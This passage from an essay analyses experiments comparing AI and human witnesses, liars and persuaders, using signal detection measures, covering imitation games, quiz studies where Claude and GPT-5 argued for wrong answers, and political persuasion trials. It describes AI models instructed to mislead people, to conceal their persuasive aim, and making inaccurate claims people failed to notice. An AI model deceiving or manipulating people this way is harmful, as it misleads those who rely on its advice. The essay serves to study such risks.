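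The statistical model can't correct every weakness in a study's design. If each judge meets only one witness, as in the 2024 GPT-4 experiment, researchers can't separate differences between judges from ordinary variation in impressions. If every AI witness is the same model with the same prompt, the result applies only to that combination, however many people judge it.

### What a crude chatbot can and cannot check

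Careless judges also push d′ towards zero. In most research, carelessness makes it harder for researchers to get the result they hope for, but it helps them when they hope to find no difference. Lakens calls this an inherent asymmetry between showing an effect and showing the absence of one. Sharing all the materials helps others check the work, but he thinks sceptics ultimately have to repeat the experiment themselves.

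Including a crude chatbot such as ELIZA tests only whether judges can catch large differences. Judges in the side-by-side games picked it out 77% of the time, but we would see the same figure if 40% of them guessed at random and the rest spotted ELIZA 95% of the time. Suppose those attentive judges can also spot a much better AI 58% of the time (a d′ of 0.3). The guessers would bring the overall figure down to 55%, cutting the advantage over chance from 8 points to about 5, even though the judges had passed the ELIZA check.

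A more informative check would use a witness that is only slightly detectable, such as the same AI with a small, deliberate fault that gives it a d′ near the margin. If the judges detect it, the experiment can reveal differences of the size that matters. The check needs about as many games as the main comparison, but without it a result near 50% is hard to interpret. The Finnish test did not include a weaker AI.

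### Which humans the AI has tied with

Even a precise tie shows only that the AI matched the humans who took part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI developers' tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for developers to report how many people made up the human baseline, how they performed and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why and justify the comparison they use instead. Reports on imitation games need the same details about the human witnesses, including their instructions and pay.

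The Finnish researchers report most of this information. They recruited from Tampere University's participant database. Sixty-six people registered, with an average age of 37, and 36 completed the experiment. The researchers didn't link the background questionnaire to the games, so we don't know whether those who finished were typical of those who registered. The only payment they mention is a raffle of four €50 gift cards.

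The humans received minimal guidance and had to question someone else while answering questions themselves, whereas the model had a detailed prompt that it had written after the researchers described the experiment. Its instructions were to use incomplete sentences, hesitate, forget details, and avoid lists and constant friendly agreement. The researchers also told the model how long the human's reply was so that it could match the length, and they acknowledge that this may have helped it.

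The model played a character aged between 18 and 35, so it may have written more colloquially than many of the people it competed with. If so, judges who took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human would have tended to choose the model. Researchers could test how much this mattered by giving the human witnesses the same advice as the model and paying them for each judge they convince. A model that ties with volunteers entered in a raffle might still lose to people paid to win, just as an AI that out-argues online workers may not out-argue expert persuaders.

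## Experiments on lies and misleading advice

An experiment on lying has the same structure as an imitation game, except that the judge decides whether a statement is true instead of whether a witness is human. The same formulas apply if H is the share of true statements that judges believe and F is the share of false statements they believe. Sensitivity, d′, then measures how well judges tell truth from falsehood, and a negative criterion means they lean towards believing what they hear.

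### How well people catch human liars

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), the usual source for the human baseline, combined 206 research reports covering 24,483 judges. The judges assessed strangers without a polygraph or special training. They correctly classified 61.3% of true statements and 47.6% of lies, or about 54% overall, so they believed 52.4% of the lies. These rates give a d′ of 0.23 and a criterion of −0.17. The abstract's rounded figures of 61% and 47% give a d′ of 0.20, and Bond and DePaulo found an average d′ of 0.24 across 207 groups of judges. People are thus slightly worse at telling a stranger's lie from the truth than they were at telling GPT-4 from a human in 2024.

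The lean towards believing is called *truth bias*. It makes people more accurate with honest statements than with lies, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine calls the veracity effect. Overall accuracy therefore depends on how many of the statements are true. The model he developed with Hee Sun Park is a weighted average:

accuracy = share of truths × accuracy for truths + share of lies × accuracy for lies

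With Bond and DePaulo's rates, judges would be right 50% of the time if 20% of the statements were true, 54% if half were, and 59% if 80% were. Their d′ would be 0.23 in all three cases. Levine, Clare and colleagues tested this prediction in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants (*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*). In each experiment, accuracy rose linearly with the share of truths, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched.

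Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make an accusation more reliable. If 80% of statements are true, fewer than a quarter of the judges' "lie" verdicts will be right, because there are so many true statements to misjudge. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* therefore recommends that researchers report accuracy separately for truths and lies, along with the proportions of each. Its authors expect most everyday statements to be true.

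In the older research, ranking groups of judges by percentage correct gives almost the same order as ranking them by d′. Of Bond and DePaulo's 384 groups, 343 judged equal numbers of truths and lies. The groups differed mainly in how suspicious they were. Those that caught more lies also tended to misjudge more truths, with a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths. Problems arise when researchers compare two sources, such as a human and an AI system, and one is more believable whether or not it is lying.

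### Why the AI has to tell the truth as well

Suppose an experiment finds that people believe 60% of an AI system's lies, compared with 52% of human lies. Whether this is evidence that the AI is a better liar depends on how often people believe the AI when it tells the truth.

| AI's true statements believed | AI's lies believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 60% | 0.24 | −0.37 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | −0.25 |
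| 52% | 60% | −0.20 | −0.15 |

In the top row, people can tell the AI's lies from its truths as well as they can with humans, but they believe the AI more. In the middle row, the AI's lies are as convincing as its truths, and in the bottom row they are more convincing. An experiment in which the AI only lies can't distinguish these cases, so it can measure how much harm the lies do but not whether the AI has a particular skill at lying.

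A fair comparison needs true and false statements from both humans and AI, assigned at random and on the same topics. Researchers can then calculate d′ and the criterion separately for each source.

The AI and the humans it is compared with also need the same medium and similar stakes. Bond and DePaulo found that judges called 59% of audio messages truthful but only 52% of silent videos. Judges also believed speakers less often if they had a special reason to want to be believed (53%, against 57% for others). Bond and DePaulo suggest that people who fear being disbelieved start to look like the popular stereotype of a liar, even when they are honest. An AI that writes calm text could therefore be believed more often than nervous humans on video without being any better at lying.

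### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* that most earlier work on AI persuasion tested only persuasion towards the truth. Their experiment tests both human and AI persuaders, arguing for both correct and incorrect answers. They recruited 1,242 people through Prolific, of whom 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, common illusions and forecasts. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

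For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when quiz-takers chose the answer they argued for, and quiz-takers earned money for answering correctly. The quiz-takers knew their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

| Adviser | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
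| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.32 | −0.55 |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 1.42 | −0.33 |

Claude mainly made people more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. The difference of 0.22 in the criterion is far too large to be due to chance. The difference of 0.10 in d′ could be due to chance, since a rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives a 95% interval from about 0.27 lower for Claude to 0.07 higher. It may also be partly an artefact, because quiz-takers varied more in how often they accepted wrong answers from Claude than from humans, and averaging over people who differ in how readily they accept advice lowers d′.

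Most of Claude's advantage over humans in getting wrong answers accepted is what we would expect from greater trust alone. The advantage was 10 percentage points for wrong answers and only 3 for right ones, which could suggest a special talent for deception. But as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, people already accepted 85% of the right answers from humans, which left little room for improvement. If quiz-takers had been as good at telling Claude's right advice from its wrong advice as they were with humans, and had still accepted 88.6% of its right answers, they would have accepted about 42% of its wrong ones, compared with the 46% they actually accepted.

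The results followed the same pattern in the follow-up with another language model, DeepSeek v3. Liu and colleagues report that it significantly outperformed humans with wrong answers (35% against 28%) but not with right ones (92% against 90%). In signal detection terms, d′ was similar (1.79 for DeepSeek and 1.84 for humans) but the criterion was lower for DeepSeek (−0.50 against −0.35), so participants were mostly just more willing to believe it. This comparison is weaker because the human results come from the first study and participants were not randomly assigned between the two.

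A discrepancy in the paper affects how the persuaders compare with no persuader. Accepting an argument for the right answer is the same as answering correctly, so the acceptance rates should match the accuracy figures. But quiz-takers' published accuracy was 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and 78.0% when a human did, several points below the acceptance rates. Using the accuracy figures throughout, d′ is 1.06 for Claude and 1.09 for humans, so the conclusion about the two persuaders holds. People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time, which is also equivalent to a d′ of 1.06, so on these figures neither persuader changed people's ability to find the right answer. With the higher acceptance rates, both would have improved it.

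### Is it foolish to accept so much advice?

Half of the advice in the quiz was wrong, so the best criterion was zero and the quiz-takers were too trusting. But they had no way of knowing how much of the advice was wrong. By the formula for the best criterion, −0.55 with a d′ of 1.32 is ideal when about two thirds of the advice is right. The quiz-takers' criterion for humans would suit advice that is right 62% of the time. Someone whose assistant is right 90% of the time should be much more trusting than the quiz-takers were.

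Whether Claude's extra persuasiveness helps people also depends on how often its advice is right. People gain about 3.5 points from the extra persuasiveness on questions where the advice is right and lose about 10 where it is wrong. They are therefore better off with Claude than with a human adviser who is right equally often only if at least 75% of the advice is right (or 62%, using the accuracy figures).

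People became warier of Claude during the quiz. Its overall advantage over humans began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question. Acceptance of its wrong answers fell by 1.6 points per question, while acceptance of its right answers fell by 0.45 points, which could be chance. Much of the change was a general loss of trust rather than a better ability to spot bad advice. Over ten questions, these trends would raise d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, by only about 0.15, while the criterion would shift by 0.28 towards rejecting advice.

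Noticing that Claude had argued for a wrong answer seems to have been one reason quiz-takers accepted less of its advice. After they had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, they accepted 60.5% of its later advice, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Acceptance of human persuaders' advice showed no such drop.

Claude's style may explain why people trusted it more than the humans. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with the humans' 14, and used more words such as "completely" and "definitely". Liu and colleagues tested five features of its language together, and only these words of extreme certainty helped to explain its advantage. Sounding certain should make both right and wrong advice more persuasive, which fits a shift in the criterion. But nobody varied the style experimentally, so these words may only accompany whatever caused the advantage.

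### An assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave advisers a consistent record, since a quiz-taker can't learn much about an adviser that is right half the time at random. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

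The adviser in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5. The table shows how often participants switched to its answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Told the right answers after each chat? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |

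The rates are lower in the third experiment because its last question was the one participants had answered correctly with the most confidence. In the first two, it was one they were unsure about, so many might have changed their answer anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance in the first experiment, but only about 3% in the third. Chance could therefore explain much of the 61% rate in the first experiment.

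People lost trust in a bad adviser only when they received feedback. Without it, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the adviser's influence. Even with feedback, the good adviser's influence was no higher in the last conversation than at the start. People seem to begin with a high level of trust and lower it when they see evidence of mistakes.

But the 67% and 21% are only rates of accepting false advice, because the last piece of advice in the third experiment was always wrong. Without matching rates for true advice, they don't show that feedback taught people to recognise bad advice. People who had learned to distrust the adviser might also have rejected a correct answer. Some participants got no conversation, only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. With feedback, they followed it 25% of the time if earlier messages had been right and 6% if they had been wrong.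 Since the message contained no argument, they must have been responding to the source's record. Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between messages and conversations in how much the record mattered, so people in the conversations may have been responding to it too.

If people know that an adviser is always wrong, it is as useful as one that is always right, because with two options they can choose the other answer. But after four errors and four corrections, most participants in the first experiment were still following the always-wrong adviser. They noticed the errors but were unsure of the cause. On a seven-point scale, they gave the adviser 5.7 for having made mistakes and 5.9 for having been told to mislead them.

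### Ability depends on what the judge already knows

In the fifth conversation of the first experiment, which included both true and false advice, people accepted 82% of the false advice and 76% of the true advice. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that people could tell the two apart. In the opening conversations of the first two experiments, they accepted 84% of true advice and 57% of false advice, a d′ of about 0.8. GPT-4.5 was the adviser in both cases, but the questions differed, since the opening conversations were about answers people felt sure of.

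Jones and colleagues confirmed this pattern across all four experiments. The AI persuaded participants who were 50% confident in their original answer only about 1 percentage point more often when its claim was true than when it was false. At 90% confidence, the gap was about 17 points. Confident participants were hard to persuade when their original answer was right, but confidence made less difference when it was wrong.

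A d′ for advice depends on how easy the questions are as well as on the adviser. People will seem better at spotting an adviser's false claims when the questions are easier, so human and AI advisers need to argue about the same questions.

### GPT-5 against other participants

The fourth experiment does this, with GPT-5 as the AI adviser and other participants as the human advisers. Everyone being advised got feedback, and half of the claims in the last conversation were true. Again, the adviser always disagreed with the person's original answer.

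| Adviser | True claim accepted | False claim accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 0.44 | −0.55 |
| Another participant | 65% | 33% | 0.83 | +0.03 |

People were much more inclined to accept GPT-5's claims. They may also have been worse at telling the true ones from the false ones, but the evidence is weak, with only 263 final conversations in total (p = 0.27 in the published test). The difference in d′, which measures this ability, is in the same direction as the one for Claude, so a small loss of discernment with AI advisers is plausible. The difference in how readily people accepted claims is well established in both studies.

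Afterwards, 94% of the people who had talked to GPT-5 correctly said that it was an AI, so mistaking the AI for a person doesn't explain the result. Those who had talked to a human were evenly divided on whether they had talked to a human or an AI.

The human baseline here is lower than in the quiz. Jones and colleagues describe hourly pay rather than a bonus for persuading, and their human advisers abandoned the position they were supposed to defend in 39 of 614 conversations. GPT-5 never did so in 702. If the humans gave up mostly when defending false claims, as the AI advisers did in the earlier experiments, the results would overstate how well people resist a determined human liar.

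Some of these "lies" were also sincere, because an adviser who had got a question wrong might be asked to defend the answer they believed. Only the false claims that advisers had rejected resemble the lies in Bond and DePaulo's studies, where speakers knew that what they were saying was untrue. In the last conversation, advisers succeeded with 26% of these claims, compared with 43% of the false claims they had originally believed. This difference is uncertain (p = 0.051 for the interaction with truth), and the questions may have differed too, but it suggests that researchers should record what human advisers believe as well as whether their claims are true.

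The experiment doesn't show whether people would trust a consistently wrong human as much as a consistently wrong AI, because its advisers had been right either all or half of the time. The question in the paper's title needs an always-wrong human adviser as a baseline. GPT-5 persuaded people in 90% of the last conversations when it had always been right before, and in 55% when it had been right half of the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which are not significantly different. People thus responded more to the AI's record than to the human's.

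### The same guidance under two labels

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) showed 295 people 40 real and 40 synthetic faces, each with a prediction labelled as coming from humans or from an AI. The researchers had made up all the predictions, half of which were wrong, so only the label differed between the "human" and "AI" advice.

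Pearson and colleagues report a d′ of 0.87 for the AI label and 0.94 for the human label, with criteria of −0.32 and −0.27. Neither measure differed significantly between the labels. They interpret d′ as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones and the negative criterion as a tendency to answer "real". But they count a hit when someone classifies a face correctly after correct guidance, and a false alarm when someone classifies it incorrectly after incorrect guidance. In both cases the person has followed the guidance, so the criterion measures a tendency to follow guidance rather than a tendency to answer "real".

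Because the researchers balanced the two kinds of face, someone who called all 80 faces real would follow half of the correct guidance and half of the incorrect guidance. Their criterion would be zero, despite the strongest possible bias towards "real". The published counts also fit the other reading. People with the AI label followed correct guidance for 30.5 faces out of 40 and incorrect guidance for 17.9, which gives a d′ of 0.85 and a criterion of −0.29, close to the published averages.

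Pearson and colleagues also conclude that people used the guidance strategically, because they followed it more when it was right. On average, people's answers matched the guidance for 30.3 of 40 faces when it was correct and 17.3 of 40 when it was incorrect. But people who ignored the guidance and judged the faces themselves would show the same pattern. In an earlier study without guidance, people were right 67% of the time, so they would have agreed with about 26.8 of 40 correct predictions and 13.2 of 40 incorrect ones. The guidance seems to have added about four faces to each figure. It made people agree with it more often whether it was right or wrong and left their accuracy almost unchanged, much as the persuaders did in the quiz when we use its accuracy figures. The participants who said they had not used the guidance showed the biggest gap between correct and incorrect guidance, which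 is hard to reconcile with strategic use.

The lack of a difference between labels is compatible with the results for Claude and GPT-5. Pearson's "AI" gave the same bare predictions as the "humans", so it couldn't argue better or sound more certain. Together, the studies suggest that AI advisers' advantage comes more from what they write than from being known as AI, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

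### When there is no right answer

All of these calculations require questions with known correct answers. If a chatbot persuades someone to support a higher minimum wage, nobody can mark the new opinion as a hit or a false alarm, so d′ can't be calculated. An experimenter could still have humans and AI systems argue for and against the same policy and measure how far people's opinions move towards the side they hear. That would show how readily people follow each source, but not whether they are more likely to follow it when they should.

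Researchers can check the factual claims in a political argument, and listeners may not notice when those claims are inaccurate. But an argument can also mislead by leaving things out, even if every sentence in it is true. Jones and colleagues found misleading statements hard to identify even in conversations about science questions, where two people coding the transcripts agreed only modestly on which ones were misleading.

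Liu and colleagues note that their quiz-takers had no prior reason to distrust their partner and little to lose socially by changing their minds, whereas a political opinion may be tied to someone's friends and identity. People could therefore be harder to persuade about politics than about trivia. But they may never get the feedback that made participants wary of a bad adviser, because, as Jones and colleagues point out, some political questions are never decisively resolved.

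## Persuasion experiments with human persuaders as the comparison

Researchers measure how far people's political opinions move after they talk to an AI system or a human, and compare both groups with a control group. They use this measure because they can't calculate d′ for a change of opinion.

### Subtracting one effect from another

Suppose people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Researchers assign them at random to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a chat about gardening. Ratings rise by 14 points after the AI, 8 after the human and 3 after the gardening chat, perhaps because some people drift towards agreement when asked twice. The AI's persuasive effect is then 11 points and the human's is 5. The AI's advantage is

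(AI − control) − (human − control) = AI − human

or 6 points. The control group cancels out, so an experiment without one can still show which persuader did better. But it can't show whether either of them persuaded anybody, and it gets ratios wrong. Here the AI was 2.2 times as persuasive as the human, while the raw changes of 14 and 8 would suggest 1.75 times.

Some people move towards whatever they have just heard, and others give the answer they think the researcher wants. Random assignment makes both habits about equally common in the AI and human groups, so they cancel out when one group's result is subtracted from the other's. They cancel less completely in a comparison with a control group that chatted about an unrelated topic such as gardening, because those participants can't tell from the chat which answer the researcher wants. Part of an effect measured against a control group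 may therefore come from participants trying to please the researcher.

A reaction that occurs in only one group doesn't cancel out when the groups are compared. People who realise that their partner is a machine may find it easier to concede, since no other person sees them do it, or they may resist because they distrust machines. Either reaction affects the AI's measured advantage over human persuaders.

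### AI against five groups of humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments of this kind, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, the persuader argued for one of ten UK policy positions in a text chat, and the median chat lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The outcome was the average of three ratings from 0 to 100.

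These experiments differ from others in the range of human persuaders they tested. The first group were ordinary people from Prolific, and the second had won a four-round persuasion tournament on the same site. The third were debaters of world-championship standard, who each had about an hour and a half of practice conversations. Some of them later returned with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The last group were 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. They earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare. The experts could win bonuses of £1,000.

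| Persuader | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | about 9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | about 7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI | about 13.9 | – |

(The leads over the first two groups come from subtracting their effects from 13.9, the average for the AI in the first two experiments. The others are published comparisons within a single experiment, so they differ slightly from what subtraction would give.)

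The AI was more persuasive than every human group, but its advantage depended heavily on the group. It was about three times as persuasive as ordinary people and about 1.4 times as persuasive as coached debaters. A report that says only "more persuasive than humans" could mean either result.

Professional canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, who were amateurs chosen for their results in this format, so long experience of a related task doesn't guarantee a strong human baseline. The winners' 7.2 comes from new conversations held after the tournament, so it isn't inflated by lucky rounds. The debaters' rise from 8.3 to 9.7 after coaching is harder to interpret, because they had also had more practice by then.

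The debaters as a group didn't match the AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual who exceeded it. Each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to measure one person well, so the case against exceptional individuals depends on an estimate of how much persuaders differ once chance is removed. The estimated standard deviation was about 0.7 points, which would put a debater as good as the AI eight standard deviations above the average debater. If the true figure were 2 points, about one debater in 400 would be that good. The researchers' model could not detect any differences among the uncoached debaters, so they used the 0.7 estimated from all groups together.

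Dropout can make randomly assigned groups less comparable, because the people who stay may differ from those who leave. In the first two experiments, people were somewhat more likely to leave after talking to a human than after talking to the AI. The AI remained more persuasive even under worst-case assumptions about the missing answers.

### Donations, and what remained months later

An AI that beats humans at changing attitudes might not beat them at getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions, which raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not collect the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across 15 versions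 and 0.18 across eight. Prompting the AI to give information about the issue worked well for changing attitudes but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. All eight strategies in the second experiment added between 16 and 24 points, and with so little variation a modest correlation would be easy to miss.

*AI out-persuades expert humans* tested this directly with a donation experiment. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a chat with Claude Opus 4.6, a canvasser or a control partner. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, so the cause suited them. The AI was told to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

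The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is fairly precise, with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 18.1. According to the abstract, the AI was more than three times as effective, but this ratio is uncertain because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, partly because the control group had only 341 people. If the AI stayed 14.7 pence ahead, the ratio would be about 11 at the bottom of that interval and 2.3 at the top. It is safer to say that the AI raised about 15 pence more per person, mostly because donors gave more, though the share of people who donated was also 6 percentage points higher.

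In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted all the participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered the attitude questions, most of the change in their attitudes had disappeared.

| | Right after the conversation | Months later | 95% interval months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans' effect | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
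| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

The AI was still ahead, but its lead had shrunk to about a quarter of its earlier size. The human effect was no longer detectable, though the interval allows for an effect of nearly 2 points. As Hackenburg and colleagues argue, a change that lasts for months is hard to attribute to politeness towards the researcher, but this argument is weaker for the part of the effect that faded. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, people received another £1. The AI group gave 1.4 pence more than the canvassers' group, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so the result neither shows nor rules out a small lasting difference.

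### Holding the AI to human speed

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. The researchers also ran a version of the AI with limits on message length and speed to find out how much these differences mattered.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore changed the requested length every day so that the average would come out right by the end:

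next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

The target length for the model's remaining conversations is (E − pM) / (1 − p), where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already finished. If the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, the target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. The final averages were 55 words and 92 seconds. This matches the typical message length and delay, though individual messages could still be longer or shorter.

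With these limits, the AI lost 4.2 points and tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The 90% interval runs from about −1.4 to 1.3, so an equivalence test with a margin of 1.5 points would succeed. That margin is little more than a third of the AI's 4.1-point lead without limits. The evidence for a tie is much stronger here than in the Finnish imitation game.

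With its speed and length limited, the AI tied with coached debaters, the strongest human group. Its effect under these limits works out at about 9.7 points, roughly twice that of ordinary people. Speed and length can therefore account for the AI's lead over coached debaters, but probably not for all of its lead over ordinary people, unless they typed far less than the debaters did.

Even with these limits, the two sides differed in other ways. The AI could compose its message at once and then wait, while a debater had to think, recall facts and type within the same minute and a half. The chat software stopped human persuaders from typing while their partner was replying, and it blocked pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text. Debaters might do better if they could paste from a file of prepared paragraphs. The test also changed length and delay together, so we can't tell which of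 the two reduced the AI's persuasiveness more.

### Two fair comparisons

The two experiments measure different things, so both results can be right. The unrestricted experiment measures the effect when each side works as it normally would, which was a lead of 4.1 points. At equal output, which is what the restricted experiment tests, the two sides tied.

A campaign manager choosing between a chatbot and a team of debaters has no reason to slow the chatbot down, because speed is part of its ability, just as training is part of a debater's. There is also no obvious point at which to stop removing advantages. If we equalise speed and length, a critic could ask us to equalise knowledge too, and two persuaders who are equal in everything relevant are bound to tie.

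Equal output matters for the claim that the AI argues better, because an AI that wins by writing five times as much has not shown that it can find words no human would think of. The restricted result is also the better guide to settings that limit everybody, such as short text messages or a timed debate. It may be relevant to speech as well, because the debaters wrote about 34 words a minute and people talk several times faster, so a spoken conversation could remove much of their handicap. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that speech differs from text in other ways, and they didn't test it.

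The effect as deployed is the more relevant of the two for judging what a persuasive chatbot could do to public opinion, but this experiment measures only part of it. The participants were paid to spend 14 minutes in conversation, but a campaign would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to include that step in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded, against $100 for traditional methods. They also judged the traditional methods much easier to expand, so a chatbot campaign could cost less per voter and still persuade fewer people.

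### More claims, true or false

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that speed and length matter so much because they let the AI give more information. An automated system counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI and about 12 from the restricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. Once the analysis allowed for the number of claims, the gap between AI and humans was no longer significant.

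This evidence is weaker than the test of speed and length because persuaders were not randomly assigned a number of claims to make. Averages over hundreds of conversations also fit the pattern much more closely than individual conversations do. Participants' ratings of their partner give some further support. With the limits in place, they rated the AI's arguments, and how much they had learned from it, about 12 points lower out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points.

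The AI used fewer words such as "completely" than the human persuaders did, so sounding certain doesn't seem to explain its advantage here, although it helped to explain Claude's advantage in the quiz experiment. The humans also didn't lose because they relied too much on facts. In 71% of human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

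Tom Stafford, a psychologist quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, considers this good news for human reasonableness because it suggests that facts change people's minds. But people seemed not to notice when the facts were wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with feeling that one had learned something, and about equally associated with persuasion.

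This is the closest equivalent to a low d′ in political conversation, since people seemed barely able to tell true statements from false ones. The automated checker will have made some mistakes, which would weaken any correlation, so 0.05 may slightly understate people's real ability.

### Did people know they were talking to an AI?

The researchers didn't tell participants in these experiments whether their partner was human or AI. They also didn't ask participants to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question might have made them suspicious in later ones. That is a sensible reason, but it means the researchers had no direct measure of what participants believed about their partners.

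Many participants probably knew they were talking to an AI, since hardly any human can send 294 words within a second. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, people rated it 7.5 points more humanlike. In other experiments that did ask, people usually recognised the AI, as they did with GPT-5 in the last experiment by Jones and colleagues. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a persuasive chatbot, and 98–99% knew it was a chatbot, even in the group that had seen no label.

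People can therefore work out who or what their partner is even when researchers don't tell them. Some of the AI's lead of 4 to 9 points could be a reaction to being persuaded by a machine. To estimate that reaction, researchers have kept the message the same and changed what people were told about its source.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as paying college athletes. The arguments raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose 1.0 point less among people told that an expert AI had written the text than among people told that a human expert had, with a 95% interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. Among people who believed the label, the gap was 1.8 points and close to significant (p = 0.063). Older readers reacted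 more strongly against the AI label.

The same seems to hold in conversation. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. It was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI, and the uncertainty in that comparison is less than a fifth of the chatbot's total effect. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) told some people that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert". The label did not significantly change how much people's confidence in a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief fell. But only 45% of those with the "expert" clearly took it for a human, which weakens the test.

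If these results carry over to the debaters and canvassers, being recognised as an AI can't explain why the AI won. Recognition would have helped the AI by at most about 1 point, on Gallegos's figures, and might have hurt it by 3.

Not all the evidence agrees. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people lost more of their belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories when they thought the chatbot was a human, according to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. Boissin and colleagues cite a working paper in which AI-written corrections of false claims worked better under a human expert's name. Both results suggest that the AI label makes messages less persuasive, which strengthens the case that the AI won because of what it wrote.

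In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's own test of a label, support for a policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it, and an equivalence test excluded a difference of more than 3.7 points. But nearly everyone already knew that they were talking to an AI, so the experiment shows only that a label adds little when people can already recognize a chatbot. A regulator might want to know that, but it doesn't show what would happen if people believed they were talking to a human.

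A third group in that experiment also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. In this group, the chatbot's effect fell to 6.3 points, half of what it was otherwise. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* likewise reports that people found a chatbot less persuasive if they had reason to think it politically biased. People thus seem to care more about a persuader's aims than about whether it is an AI. When comparing AI with human persuaders, researchers should tell people the same things about both persuaders' aims, because telling them different things could change the results by as much as the AI's whole lead over the debaters.

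### Earlier comparisons

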